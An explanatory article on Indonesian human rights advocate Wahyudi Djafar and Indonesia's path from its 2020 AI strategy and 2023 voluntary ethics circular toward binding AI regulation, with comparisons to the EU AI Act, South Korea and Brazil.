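# Wahyudi Djafar on Indonesia's AI rules: from voluntary ethics to binding law

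## Wahyudi Djafar and the national AI strategy of 2020

Wahyudi Djafar is an Indonesian advocate for human rights and data protection who became head of the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), a human rights organisation in Jakarta. In 2024 he urged the Indonesian government to follow its voluntary guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence with binding law. He cited the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their level of risk. Indonesia then had two general documents on AI, a national strategy from 2020 and a ministerial circular on ethics from 2023, and neither had legal force. Djafar's public record on AI is limited and consists mostly of short remarks in news reports. Statements by ELSAM or by coalitions of civil society groups are not necessarily his own.

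Djafar worked on privacy well before he spoke about AI. In *Data Regulation Legislation in Indonesia*, a talk for Germany's Goethe-Institut, he explained the progress of the country's first data protection bill and the concepts it included. The institute introduced him as ELSAM's deputy director of research, focusing on the right to privacy, freedom of expression and security sector reform. He had also handled many judicial review cases on human rights at the Constitutional Court, which can strike down acts of parliament that conflict with the constitution. Such work was typical of ELSAM, which was founded in August 1993 and, according to Devex's *Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)*, exists to develop, promote and protect civil, political and other human rights.

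The campaign for a data protection law had not yet succeeded in early 2019, when Djafar discussed it on a University of Melbourne podcast. Introducing the episode, Indonesia at Melbourne noted that the use of citizens' data remained largely unregulated. No law would be passed before that April's elections, in which observers expected candidates to use big data to target voters.

Djafar became ELSAM's executive director some time after May 2019, when Wahyu Wagiman, the interviewee in FORUM-ASIA's *We need to listen to and learn from those involved* (2019), still held the post. Djafar had the title by the time of the public discussion on binding AI rules reported in VOI's *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo*. (Kominfo is the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, since renamed the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi.) These accounts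 give no departure date or later position for him, so his current role is unclear.

### Which instruments can bind

Djafar's demand is about the legal form of AI rules as much as their content. Law No. 12 of 2011 on the formation of legislation ranks Indonesia's legal instruments in a strict order, with the constitution at the top and the instruments that matter for AI policy below it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can do |
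|---|---|---|
| Act (*undang-undang*) | Parliament together with the president | Create rights, duties and criminal penalties |
| Government regulation | The president, to carry out an act | Spell out an act's duties and attach administrative sanctions |
| Presidential regulation (*Perpres*) | The president, without a vote of parliament | Set binding rules to carry out higher law or run the government; no criminal penalties |
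| Ministerial regulation | A minister | Bind those it covers, if higher law orders it or the minister has authority over the subject; no criminal penalties |
| Circular letter | A minister or other official | Instruct or advise; no new duties or penalties for the public |

Only acts and the regulations of provinces, regencies and cities may contain criminal penalties. An agency can still enforce lower-ranking rules by warning a company or withdrawing its licence, if a higher law provides the basis. A circular letter is outside the statutory ranking.

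According to an article by the Indonesian law firm IABF on the legal directory Chambers, a 2025 ministerial regulation requires companies in the business of AI programming to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, and to report to the ministry every year on data security and governance. The 2023 circular covers some of the same subjects, but as a list of ethical values rather than binding duties.

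Two laws already apply to some uses of AI, though neither regulates AI as such. Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law) covers data about any identified or identifiable person. The "data controller", who decides the purpose of the processing and controls it, must secure the data in proportion to the risk. The law also prohibits unlawful collection, disclosure and use. Since an AI system is not a legal person in Indonesia, IABF's lawyers conclude that responsibility falls on the party operating it. Law No. 11 of 2008 on Electronic Information and Transactions (the EIT Law), as amended, covers online activity more broadly. It gives electronic documents and signatures legal standing, imposes duties on operators of electronic systems, and criminalizes hacking and certain kinds of online content, including defamation.

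### The strategy and its missing regulation

Indonesia's first general statement on AI, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045 (Stranas KA), is a policy document and had none of these legal forms. The government launched it in August 2020. Bambang Brodjonegoro, then minister of research and technology, wrote in the foreword to BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) that later AI rules and legislation could refer to the strategy.

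BPPT, the state Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, set up five working groups to write the strategy, with members from government, universities, industry and professional communities. The ethics and policy group had nineteen members from ministries, universities, AI associations, the financial regulator, the cyber security agency and three technology companies. No member represented a human rights organisation. One of the companies was Nodeflux, an AI firm that, according to Asia Society, had worked with the national police on surveillance at the 2018 Asian Games.

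The drafters chose five priority sectors: health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. The roadmap for 2020–2024 has 83 programmes in four focus areas that cut across these sectors: 38 in research and industrial innovation, 19 in talent, 17 in data and infrastructure, and 9 in ethics and policy. These counts are only a rough guide to each area's weight, since they don't measure money or effort. Still, ethics and policy has the fewest programmes, even though the drafters had listed among Indonesia's weaknesses that it had no rules on responsible AI, no body to supervise the technology and no national standard for it.

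On ethics the strategy is fuller than those nine programmes suggest. The drafters wrote that trustworthy AI must meet six conditions:

- human oversight
- technical robustness and security
- data governance and privacy
- transparency
- social and environmental wellbeing
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

The drafters distinguished three forms of human oversight. A person may be able to intervene in every decision the system makes, intervene in its design and then monitor its operation, or supervise its overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. AI must also rest on Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state, and developers must be able to test it and show that it does not threaten safety or human rights. The drafters also named automated decision-making and face recognition as technologies that could have their own rules.

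The 2020 strategy did not supply a way to enforce any of this in the meantime. It proposed an ethics commission under the science and technology act, Law No. 11 of 2019. This ad hoc, multidisciplinary commission would review whether projects are ethically acceptable, and investigate and punish breaches of codes of ethics. Those codes govern the research, development, assessment and application of technology, so the commission looks closer to a research ethics board than to a regulator of cameras already on the street. Until the commission existed, BPPT was to audit AI itself. But BPPT was also developing a government chatbot platform and a face recognition system to record civil servants' attendance, so it would have had its own products to audit.

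In 2022, during Indonesia's G20 presidency, Asia Society found that the country had no institution to oversee the ethical use of AI. An association called KORIKA was already promoting AI innovation, much as the drafters had planned, so the part of their plan for promoting AI was in place before the part for overseeing it.

BPPT's drafters wanted the president to enact the strategy as a presidential regulation, which would legally bind every stakeholder to its targets. InfoKomputer's *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave July 2020 as the planned date. But the published strategy put the regulation in the medium term, because drafting could take more than a year, and left the Ministry of Research and Technology to start the work. President Joko Widodo later merged that ministry into a new Ministry of Education, Culture, Research and Technology. In October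 2025 the government was still finalising a presidential regulation on AI, according to IABF's article.

The regulation BPPT planned would have bound agencies and companies to the strategy's targets. As described, it would not have given people harmed by AI systems any rights or remedies, even if the president had signed it on time. The drafters partly saw this, since they also called for parliament to pass the data protection bill, a cause Djafar was already working on. Parliament passed the bill in 2022.

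Djafar's own view of the strategy is harder to establish. *Indonesia sets sights on artificial intelligence in new national strategy* (Iswara, 2020), The Jakarta Post's report on the launch, quotes an ELSAM researcher, Alia Yofira Karunian, rather than Djafar. She asked for fairness, accountability and transparency as pillars of the strategy, and for a right not to be subject to automated decisions. A second version of the report, *Care needed in new national AI strategy* (Iswara, 2020), also quotes her and not him. Her remarks show that someone at ELSAM was asking for enforceable rights over AI in 2020. It is unclear whether Djafar would have said the same then, and his remarks from 2024 do not resolve this.

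### What the government bought

A strategy without legal force can still guide a government if its agencies choose to follow it. The best available test of whether Indonesian agencies did so is *Tracing the Indonesian Government's AI Technology Procurement Track from 2021 to 2024* (Alamsyah and Razmawardhana, 2025), a study of public procurement from the digital rights organisation EngageMedia.

The two researchers searched the state procurement agency's public databases for 28 keywords, covering purchases by ministries and state institutions through tender, direct procurement and direct appointment. They left out other methods because the government published too little about them. They found 264 planned procurement packages. Agencies completed 199 of these, worth 4.71 trillion rupiah, and did not carry out the other 65, about a quarter. The study's summary describes all 264 as awarded,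 but its analysis shows otherwise. Several institutions gave no clear reason for dropping their packages. This broke no rule, but the researchers consider it a failure of accountability.

The total of 4.71 trillion rupiah is best read as spending on AI and the infrastructure around it, with errors in both directions. The study's keywords include "chatbot" and "face recognition", but also "cloud computing", "Hadoop" (software for storing and processing large datasets) and the Indonesian name of the National Data Centre. Cloud services for that data centre alone cost the communications ministry about 946 billion rupiah, a fifth of the total, and much of that would count as ordinary government computing under a narrower definition of AI. The study also omits local governments and every purchase made by an excluded method, which lowers the total.

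The distribution of the money is more telling:

| Institution | Completed packages | Contract value (billion rupiah) |
|---|---|---|
| National police | 39 | 1,240 |
| Ministry of Communication and Informatics | 25 | 1,070 |
| Attorney General's Office | 4 | 473 |
| Ministry of Health | 7 | 117 |
| Ministry of Education and Culture | 9 | 42 |

The police spent nearly eight times as much as the health and education ministries together, although health and education are priority sectors in the strategy and policing is not. Food security is also a priority, but the agriculture ministry is not among the ten largest buyers. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana conclude that government purchases often deviate from Stranas KA.

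That conclusion seems right about the priorities but a little too kind to Stranas KA, which included plans for surveillance. Its proposals for quick results included public CCTV that detects whether people are wearing masks, and its attendance system for civil servants included location tracking. Its roadmap for 2025–2045 has a section on defence and security, with the police among the bodies in charge. Traffic cameras could arguably count as "mobility". The police could have found support in the strategy for much of what they bought.

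The conflict with the ethics chapter is clearer. Agencies spent 1.87 trillion rupiah on goods, 1.53 trillion on services such as cloud rental, and 62 billion, just over one per cent, on consultancy. The researchers take the consultancy figure as a sign that agencies neglected feasibility studies and policy. That figure alone is weak evidence, because civil servants can do such work without hiring anyone, but what happened with the police systems is stronger evidence.

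Between 2021 and 2024 the police bought nine packages of face recognition equipment for 606 billion rupiah. In April 2022, after a crowd assaulted the academic Ade Armando, they released the faces of alleged attackers, two of whom the technology had misidentified. The police admitted that it was not fully accurate. Their automated traffic enforcement system later ticketed an ambulance carrying an emergency patient and a city bus driving in its own lane. The police said the system reads number plates and cannot assess the circumstances. Stranas KA calls for human oversight, which might have caught such errors, but officers had no legal duty to follow the strategy. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana found no sanctions for the officers responsible and no redress mechanism for people who suffered losses. The two people misidentified in the Armando case could not rely on the PDP Law either, because parliament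 passed it only later that year.

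## The 2023 ethics circular and Djafar's reading of it

In late 2023 the communications ministry prepared its own guidance on AI ethics, again without legal force. Isaac (2023), in *Ministry Communication and Informatics prepares AI ethics guidelines guaranteeing security and rights*, reported that in mid-November officials were still taking comments on a draft from civil society, industry and academics. In the same article, Isaac paraphrased Djafar as pointing to a need for stronger regulation as AI advanced. Isaac quoted him directly on large language models, whose ability to produce content in many formats "can generate various biases". Djafar also feared disinformation, but thought AI could strengthen democracy by letting the public check official statements. "State officials can no longer lie with AI," he said. This seems optimistic, given the biases he had just described.

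Minister Budi Arie Setiadi signed the finished circular on 19 December 2023.

### What the circular asks, and of whom

The draft covered only businesses registered under code 62015, Indonesia's classification for AI-based programming, which includes consultancy and analysis. The final version added public and private electronic system operators, meaning the government bodies and companies that run websites, apps and similar systems. *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, by the law firm HBT, takes this to mean operators that do AI programming themselves. On that reading, the police could argue that the circular did not cover them, because they bought their face recognition equipment from others. But the ministry also defined the "implementation" of AI to include its marketing and use, which suggests that the circular did cover them.

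The circular also defines AI broadly, roughly as programming a computer to process or analyse data precisely. Taken literally, this would include payroll software. HBT's lawyers consider the definition broader than those in the EU, Australia and Singapore.

The core of the circular is a list of nine values, which InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces in Indonesian:

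| Value | What the ministry asks for |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Attention to equality, justice and peace in producing information and innovation |
| Humanity | Respect for human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions |
| Security | Safety of users and their data, with priority for users' rights |
| Accessibility | Equal access to AI-based technology, without discrimination |
| Transparency | Openness about the data used |
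| Credibility and accountability | Information that the public can trust and for which someone answers |
| Personal data protection | Compliance with existing data protection law |
| Sustainable development and environment | Careful thought about effects on people, the environment and other living things |
| Intellectual property | Compliance with existing intellectual property law |

The values on personal data and intellectual property mostly restate duties that operators already had. The transparency value is weak even for voluntary guidance, because the ministry wrote only that businesses "may" tell entitled users how they handle data when developing AI.

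The circular then lists seven responsibilities. Operators should protect the public, especially its data, and prevent racism and other harm to people. Developers should give users, the ministry or the public the information needed to prevent harm, and everyone should pay attention to risk and crisis management. The circular also calls for using AI to innovate and solve problems, and for complying with applicable regulations.

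The remaining responsibility, on automated decisions, is the most demanding. In the wording that InfoKomputer printed, operators must ensure that AI does not determine policies or take decisions "concerning humanity". HBT's lawyers and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) both describe a rule against AI as the *sole* determinant, but the Indonesian text has no word for "sole". The Indonesian wording allows AI to advise but never decide, while the lawyers' version would let a system do most of the deciding as long as an official had some part in it. The ministry also gave no test for which decisions concern humanity.

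The circular sets no penalties. Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, described the draft as a normative guideline and not a statutory provision. The circular also designates no supervisor. The ministry assigned supervision to "government, operators and users" together, so companies help supervise themselves. People who believe a system has discriminated against them have no complaints route under the circular. The ministry did not separate uses of AI by risk, so the same nine values apply to a photo filter and to a system that identifies suspects for the police. Each operator decides which risks are worth managing.

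### How officials expected it to work

At a press conference on 22 December, Budi Arie said that the circular was not legally binding and that existing laws, including the EIT Law and the PDP Law, would deal with violations, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. He called the circular a "bridge" to a fuller law on AI. Nandini, a legal drafter at the ministry, later answered a student's questions in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*. She wrote that the circular had limited normative force and that the ministry had chosen this form to fill a legal gap quickly, since binding rules would take longer.

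For some companies, the circular did connect to a binding duty. A 2021 ministerial regulation already required businesses under code 62015 to adopt internal ethics policies, a duty now in the 2025 regulation. HBT's lawyers point out that the circular gave these businesses guidance on what to put in those policies. This is probably its most practical legal function, though a narrow one. The nine values remained advice, and operators outside code 62015 did not have to adopt a policy.

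Nezar gave a more ambitious account of the circular's role on 19 January 2024, at a national discussion on AI ethics in Central Jakarta. He said many people had asked what use the circular was, and described it as "soft regulation" that could guide developers and serve as a base for higher-level rules. If a case arose, he said, the authorities could turn to the EIT Law, the PDP Law, other laws such as the Copyright Law, and the circular itself. InfoKomputer (2024) quotes him as saying that compliance with the circular's values would "blunt the judge's gavel", making a heavy sentence less likely, while a violation would make one more likely.

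A judge with discretion over a sentence could plausibly treat a company's disregard of official guidance as a sign of carelessness, but Nezar cited no provision requiring this. The idea also applies only when someone has broken another law. If an AI system treats people unfairly in a way that no existing law forbids, a judge has no sentence to adjust.

So the theory depends heavily on the existing laws, which make the operator responsible for an AI system. The EIT Law and Government Regulation No. 71 of 2019, which implements it, treat AI as an "electronic agent", a tool that acts automatically on behalf of its operator. According to SSEK's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia*, they exempt the operator from responsibility for losses caused by a negligent user and otherwise set out only general principles. Nezar directed AI cases to the PDP Law when the data protection authority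 meant to handle them did not exist. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), Indonesia had yet to establish the authority in January 2025, more than two years after parliament passed the law, and there had been no enforcement action on AI.

### Article 40A

A senior ministry official, whom Assegaf Hamzah & Partners do not name, suggested that the ministry had a stronger option, Article 40A of the EIT Law, if it believed an operator was not meeting the ethics requirements. Parliament had just added this article in an amendment that President Joko Widodo signed on 2 January 2024, two weeks after the circular.

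The amendment, Republik Indonesia (2024), makes the government responsible for encouraging a digital ecosystem that is "fair, accountable, safe and innovative". To that end, the government may order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take "certain actions", and the operator must obey. If the operator refuses, the government can warn it in writing, fine it, suspend it temporarily or cut off access to it. Examples of orders in the act's official explanation include making an operator add or restrict a feature, banning the feature within Indonesia, and requiring the operator to take positive steps for people its software has affected.

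On this wording the official's argument is plausible. If a recruitment system kept rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, the ministry could argue that the system was neither fair nor accountable and order the company to change it. The company's duty would come from the order and the act behind it, while the circular would help the ministry explain what it expected. The power to require positive steps is also the closest thing to a remedy in the arrangement, but only the government can use it, and Article 40A gives the rejected applicants no right to demand an order.

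HHP Law Firm is more cautious about the article's purpose in *Breaking Down the Second Amendment to the EIT Law* (2024). It reads the official explanation as aiming mainly at fair competition between digital businesses, but accepts that the words "accountable" and "safe" could in theory support orders to protect consumers.

The larger difficulty is that parliament left the details of the orders and sanctions to a government regulation. HHP's lawyers understood this would be an amendment to Regulation 71 of 2019. The ministry's review of that regulation, Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital's *Laporan Hasil Evaluasi Peraturan Perundang-undangan Bidang Komunikasi dan Informasi* (2025), shows that the government had still not brought it into line with the 2024 act. The reviewers listed conflicts and gaps on matters from electronic certificates to content moderation, but did not list Article 40A.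 In a separate plan, the ministry scheduled only studies and policy recommendations on the amendment for 2025, with further work in 2026. A company facing a fine under Article 40A in the meantime could reasonably have asked what procedure the ministry was following.

In January 2026 the ministry suspended access to Grok, the chatbot available on the social network X, over the risk of AI-generated pornography, including sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) gives the legal basis as a 2020 ministerial regulation that forbids private operators to carry or facilitate prohibited content. It mentions neither Article 40A nor the circular. Officials relied on an established content rule when they wanted to act quickly, but one case doesn't prove that the ministry considers Article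 40A unusable, since the older rule fitted pornography well. Many of the harms the circular addresses, such as a biased decision about a job or a loan, involve no prohibited content.

### Toothless, or a first step

Hadi (2023), in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say*, reported in The Jakarta Post that analysts had dismissed the circular within days because it was non-binding. They wanted the government to focus on critical infrastructure legislation, such as the cybersecurity bill, to prepare for binding AI rules. Other experts defended the circular as a crucial step towards such rules. The article's opening account names nobody on either side and does not mention Djafar, so it does not show whether he agreed with either.

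The critics were right about the circular's legal force, and the ministry hardly disputed the point. It is harder to know whether the circular was also ineffective, because a company may follow official guidance to please a regulator or prepare for stricter rules. Nezar later said in InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Pastikan Penyusunan Regulasi AI Utamakan Prinsip Inovasi* that the ministry had begun with values so that developers could check their AI against them, and that investors would want to know what regulation to expect.

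Assegaf Hamzah & Partners also thought ethical guidelines were appropriate for the time being, since they would not curb a young industry. The firm believed customers would show regulators when to move to stricter rules. That may work for a shopping app, but it works badly for police face recognition, because the people it misidentifies are not its customers and cannot switch to another provider.

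Two months after the circular, Haryanto (2024) offered a more careful defence in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*. He called the voluntary principles a "strategic move" and noted that Singapore had recently issued non-binding guidance on generative AI, but he argued that the government now had to choose a lead institution. The national research agency, BRIN, was drafting a presidential regulation on AI. The financial regulator had issued its own voluntary guideline for financial technology companies, and the cyber security agency was writing another set of ethical standards. Because no framework connected these efforts, a company could face several sets of advice with no authority able to settle conflicts between them.

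The case for the circular as a first step also depended on what would follow it, and the ministry's leaders described different next steps. In December Budi Arie spoke of a law that would have to wait for a new parliament after the 2024 elections. In January Nezar said the ministry was starting work on a ministerial regulation, which would not have to wait for parliament. Morrison Foerster, in a guide covering measures up to June 2026, about two and a half years after the circular was issued, still describes it as non-binding and as an interim framework.

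Djafar spoke at the same event as Nezar on 19 January 2024. OpenGov Asia's English report paraphrases him as saying that the circular was a valuable lesson for Indonesia in responding to AI through well-planned stages. The Indonesian version in InfoKomputer is closer to "important lesson". In a direct quote, he said, "We try to use an ethics-based approach". He added that discussion of policy would follow, along with the application of standards and ethics in AI development. He also said, again in paraphrase, that the circular would contribute to the national economy by safeguarding citizens from the risks of AI. Only OpenGov Asia reports his closing remark, that this meant "not inhibiting innovation from the technology itself" while giving citizens good protection "in the context of human rights".

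A third report, VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* (2024), has a shorter version of the same remarks. The three accounts are so similar in wording and order that they probably come from one source, so they only weakly confirm each other. The original may also leave out any criticism Djafar made.

As reported, his remarks were qualified approval. He accepted ethics as a starting point and did not call the circular toothless, but he praised a response in stages, which implies that he did not see this stage as the last. He also expected the circular to safeguard citizens, a standard its text could not meet because it gave them no one to complain to and no right to a remedy. He did not say at the event that the next stage had to be binding, and made that demand only later.

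## The 2024 proposal for binding rules and the EU AI Act as its model

Djafar called for binding rules on 26 June 2024, at a public discussion in Jakarta where ELSAM presented its recommendations on AI to the communications ministry. VOI has the fullest account of what he said but gives no date. *The Urgency of AI Regulation for Developing Countries* (Nugraha and Shinta, 2024) gives that date for a discussion with the same title, "Preparing Responsible and Trustworthy AI Regulation for Indonesia". The ministry aimed to finish a ministerial regulation on AI that year, and ELSAM's recommendations were meant to help it draft the regulation.

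### From March to June

Earlier, on 8 March, the Faculty of Philosophy at Gadjah Mada University (UGM) had held a discussion with ELSAM and the ministry on the need for AI regulation. UGM lists Djafar among the speakers but reports none of his remarks. The faculty's dean, Siti Murtiningsih, called for laws on the ethical principles of AI. Nezar said the government was still using soft regulation while it watched how industry adopted AI.

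By 6 May, according to Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (2024), Nezar had told a workshop in Jakarta that a ministerial or presidential regulation should be ready before the next government took office, and that discussion of an act would follow. At the same workshop, Djafar said such a regulation had to include general principles, the development of the industry, categories of risk, and institutions. He also argued for going beyond the circular on economic grounds. Indonesia should be part of the technology industry and not only a market for it, he said, and rules could, for example, require companies to train people in AI skills.

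In June he asked for "more binding" rules on developing and using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He said the UN General Assembly had appealed to member states to prepare regulations promptly. This overstates the resolution the assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. The resolution is not binding, and it encourages states to develop "regulatory and governance approaches", which can include voluntary ones. It also calls on states and companies to avoid or stop using AI systems that do not comply with human rights law, as *Civil Society Position Paper* (Pamungkas, Kristin and Desyana, 2025) points out. That passage would have helped him more, because a government can hardly stop a company's system without the legal power to do so.

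Djafar also said the European Union, South Korea and Brazil were already working on binding rules. He praised the EU AI Act for covering "very comprehensively" how people use AI, the actors involved, their responsibilities and how the rules are enforced.

### What ELSAM proposed

The published accounts only outline the proposal. Nugraha and Shinta describe recommendations that range from definitions to sanctions and include a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Djafar wanted a concrete definition of AI in line with other countries' rules, which would have corrected a fault in the 2023 circular. It is unclear which uses ELSAM wanted to ban, how large the penalties would have been, or what rights people harmed by AI would have had.

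His remark in May about "categories" of risk is the closest he came to endorsing risk levels. Kontan's *Microsoft*, on the same workshop, reports that he described the EU Act as risk-based, but not that he endorsed that approach. His reported praise in June mentioned neither risk levels nor specific rights. He probably wanted some grading by risk in the Indonesian rules, but he had not said in public what should follow from each grade.

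Rules limited to generative AI could miss credit scoring and face recognition, which can work without generating any content. ELSAM's interest in a general definition of AI suggests that it had wider rules in mind.

A coalition paper from July 2025 is much more specific about rights. Pamungkas and two colleagues wrote it using contributions from seventeen organisations, including ELSAM. They proposed a mix of binding law and voluntary measures, with companies required to look for, prevent and report on harm to human rights. These duties would depend on a company's size and revenue and begin after a preparation period. Pamungkas and colleagues also wanted channels for redress and a "presumption of liability", under which a company would have to prove that it was not at fault. They discussed risks to groups including women, children, journalists and people with disabilities. The paper gives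 the coalition's position a year later, and Djafar did not co-write it.

The legal form of the 2024 proposal was a larger problem than its missing details. The EU AI Act is legislation with its own system of fines, but a ministerial regulation would have had to base its sanctions on powers in existing acts, such as the PDP Law or Article 40A of the EIT Law. It would have given Djafar the binding rules he demanded but fallen well short of the EU model he praised.

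### Microsoft's involvement

VOI names the ministry, ELSAM, "Indonesian Business" and Microsoft as hosts of the June discussion. "Indonesian Business" is almost certainly the newspaper Bisnis Indonesia. InfoKomputer's *Indonesia optimalkan pemanfaatan AI dengan kebijakan afirmatif* appears to describe the same event under another title, and names ELSAM, the newspaper and Microsoft as its initiators. Ajar Edi, Microsoft's director of government affairs in Indonesia, attended that event and had also spoken at Gadjah Mada in March. The title of the May workshop included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

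The relationship predated these events. *The Economic Impact of Generative AI* (2023), by the consultancy Access Partnership, estimated that generative AI could "unlock" US$243.5 billion of productive capacity in Indonesia, close to a fifth of the country's 2022 GDP. The figure is an estimate of potential, not a forecast of growth. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Economic Opportunities with AI Technology Responsibly* (2023) describes the report as released by Access Partnership "in collaboration with ELSAM and supported by Microsoft". The technology journalist Alice Chambers calls it Microsoft-funded. VOI's account of the June discussion attributes the research to ELSAM and Access Partnership but doesn't mention Microsoft's support.

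None of this is evidence that Microsoft shaped ELSAM's proposal. Djafar's call for binding rules does not show that ELSAM was independent of the company either, because Microsoft also favoured some regulation. In October 2023 Edi said it was appropriate for policymakers to "consider new laws and regulations". To settle the question, one would need to know who paid for ELSAM's work on the proposal and who commented on its drafts.

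### How the EU Act works

The Act has rules for particular uses of AI and separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its duties fall on two main groups: "providers", who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of face images | Nobody may sell or use such systems | February 2025 |
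| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Providers document the model and summarise its training data; the most powerful models also need safety testing | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026 for most duties |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | Recruitment; exam grading; credit scoring; some police tools | Providers control risks and check the system before sale; deployers supervise its use | December 2027 |
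| High-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices | Largely the same duties, alongside product safety law | August 2028 |

The Act sets no specific duties for all other AI systems, such as spam filters and most video games. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for most other breaches are €15 million or 3%.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's central duties therefore do not yet apply.

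### A loan application under each system

Suppose a woman who runs a food stall applies for a bank loan. The bank's AI system learned mostly from the records of salaried employees, so it treats her irregular income as a sign of risk. It gives her a low score, and the bank rejects her application.

Under the 2023 circular, the bank should value inclusivity and transparency, but it does not have to test the system for bias, tell her that AI was involved or hear her complaint. The PDP Law gives her a right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects her. But the bank could reply that an employee approved the rejection, and the data protection authority that might hear her complaint did not exist in early 2025.

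The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and the provider of a scoring system has duties that begin before anyone applies for a loan. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and reduce them. It must use training data that represent the people the system will score, and check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A data set drawn mostly from salaried employees would be difficult to defend if the bank using the system also lends to street vendors. The provider must also write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

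The bank must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants that the bank is using AI to help decide. After the rejection, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the supervisory authority.

She may still not get the loan, because the Act gives her no right to credit and a fair system could also turn her down. A careless provider could also approve a biased credit scoring system, since providers assess these systems themselves before sale, with no outside body involved. But an authority could later examine the documents and logs, records that the circular does not require anyone to keep.

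Indonesia's own draft rules place credit assessment in the same category, according to Makarim &amp; Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026).

### South Korea and Brazil

Djafar also named South Korea and Brazil, which have since legislated at different speeds. In 2024 South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act and Brazil's senate passed an AI bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*.

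The South Korean act took effect in January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Its largest fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), which would matter much less to a large bank than the EU's fines. The government also promised companies a grace period before imposing any fines.

Brazil's bill, which Digital Watch's *Overview of AI policy in 10 jurisdictions* describes as a draft, needs the approval of the Chamber of Deputies to become law. Nugraha and Shinta note that it combines risk categories with protection for privacy and non-discrimination. The bill may therefore suit a human rights organisation better than the EU Act, although ELSAM stated no preference in its reported remarks.

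### Does grading by risk weaken rights?

Digital rights advocates raise the main objection to the EU model. Leufer and Hidvegi, with Alessia Zornetta, argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act departs from the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and that this undermines its protection of human rights.

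A risk-based law starts with how likely and how serious a harm is, usually across everyone affected, and allows the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, whereas a rights-based law starts with whether someone has violated a particular person's right. Suppose a credit model is accurate for 99% of applicants but wrongly rejects most applicants from one small ethnic group. Its average performance may look acceptable, but each of those rejected applicants still has a complaint about discrimination, however few they are.

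Data protection law can also apply to uses that are not listed in advance. In December 2023, without relying on a risk category, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender bases its decision heavily on the score.

One reply is that the two approaches can work together. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends a rights-based framework that includes remedies and risk-based human rights assessments. An assessment may lead to a decision not to use a system. UNDP's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* describes a Croatian school that wanted an AI system to personalise learning using grades, behaviour and, for some pupils, health data. The assessment identified six fundamental rights at stake, and the school concluded that the potential harm outweighed the benefits.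 However, a bank whose model makes money has more to gain from ignoring such a result than a school does.

The better reply is that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the risk-based law adds to a European applicant's rights rather than replacing them. This reply is weaker for Indonesia. If a country adopted the Act's risk categories without a functioning data protection authority, it would import only half of the European arrangement, and the objection would be largely right. Djafar probably did not want this, given his long campaign for data protection, and in May 2024 he said that new AI rules would be linked to the PDP Law.

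### Does the Act follow risk?

Other critics accept risk-based regulation but argue that the EU did not carry it out. The Act excludes military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous uses, and leaves self-driving cars mostly to other legislation. Lawmakers set the high-risk list through political negotiation and published little evidence for their choices. The Act also has no general test that weighs a system's benefits against its risks.

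The EU AI Act's risk categories can be rough. For example, the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk whether a person is applying for a small instalment plan or a mortgage. The same entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud, although a false alarm could leave someone unable to use a bank account.

The Act lets the European Commission change the list, and lets the provider of a listed system avoid the high-risk duties by showing that the system poses no significant risk. Credit scoring cannot use this exception because it profiles people. A fixed list is also practical because a bank can tell in advance whether the rules apply. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, Lund, a commercial lawyer, similarly says that regulation provides legal certainty and a baseline of trust for business.

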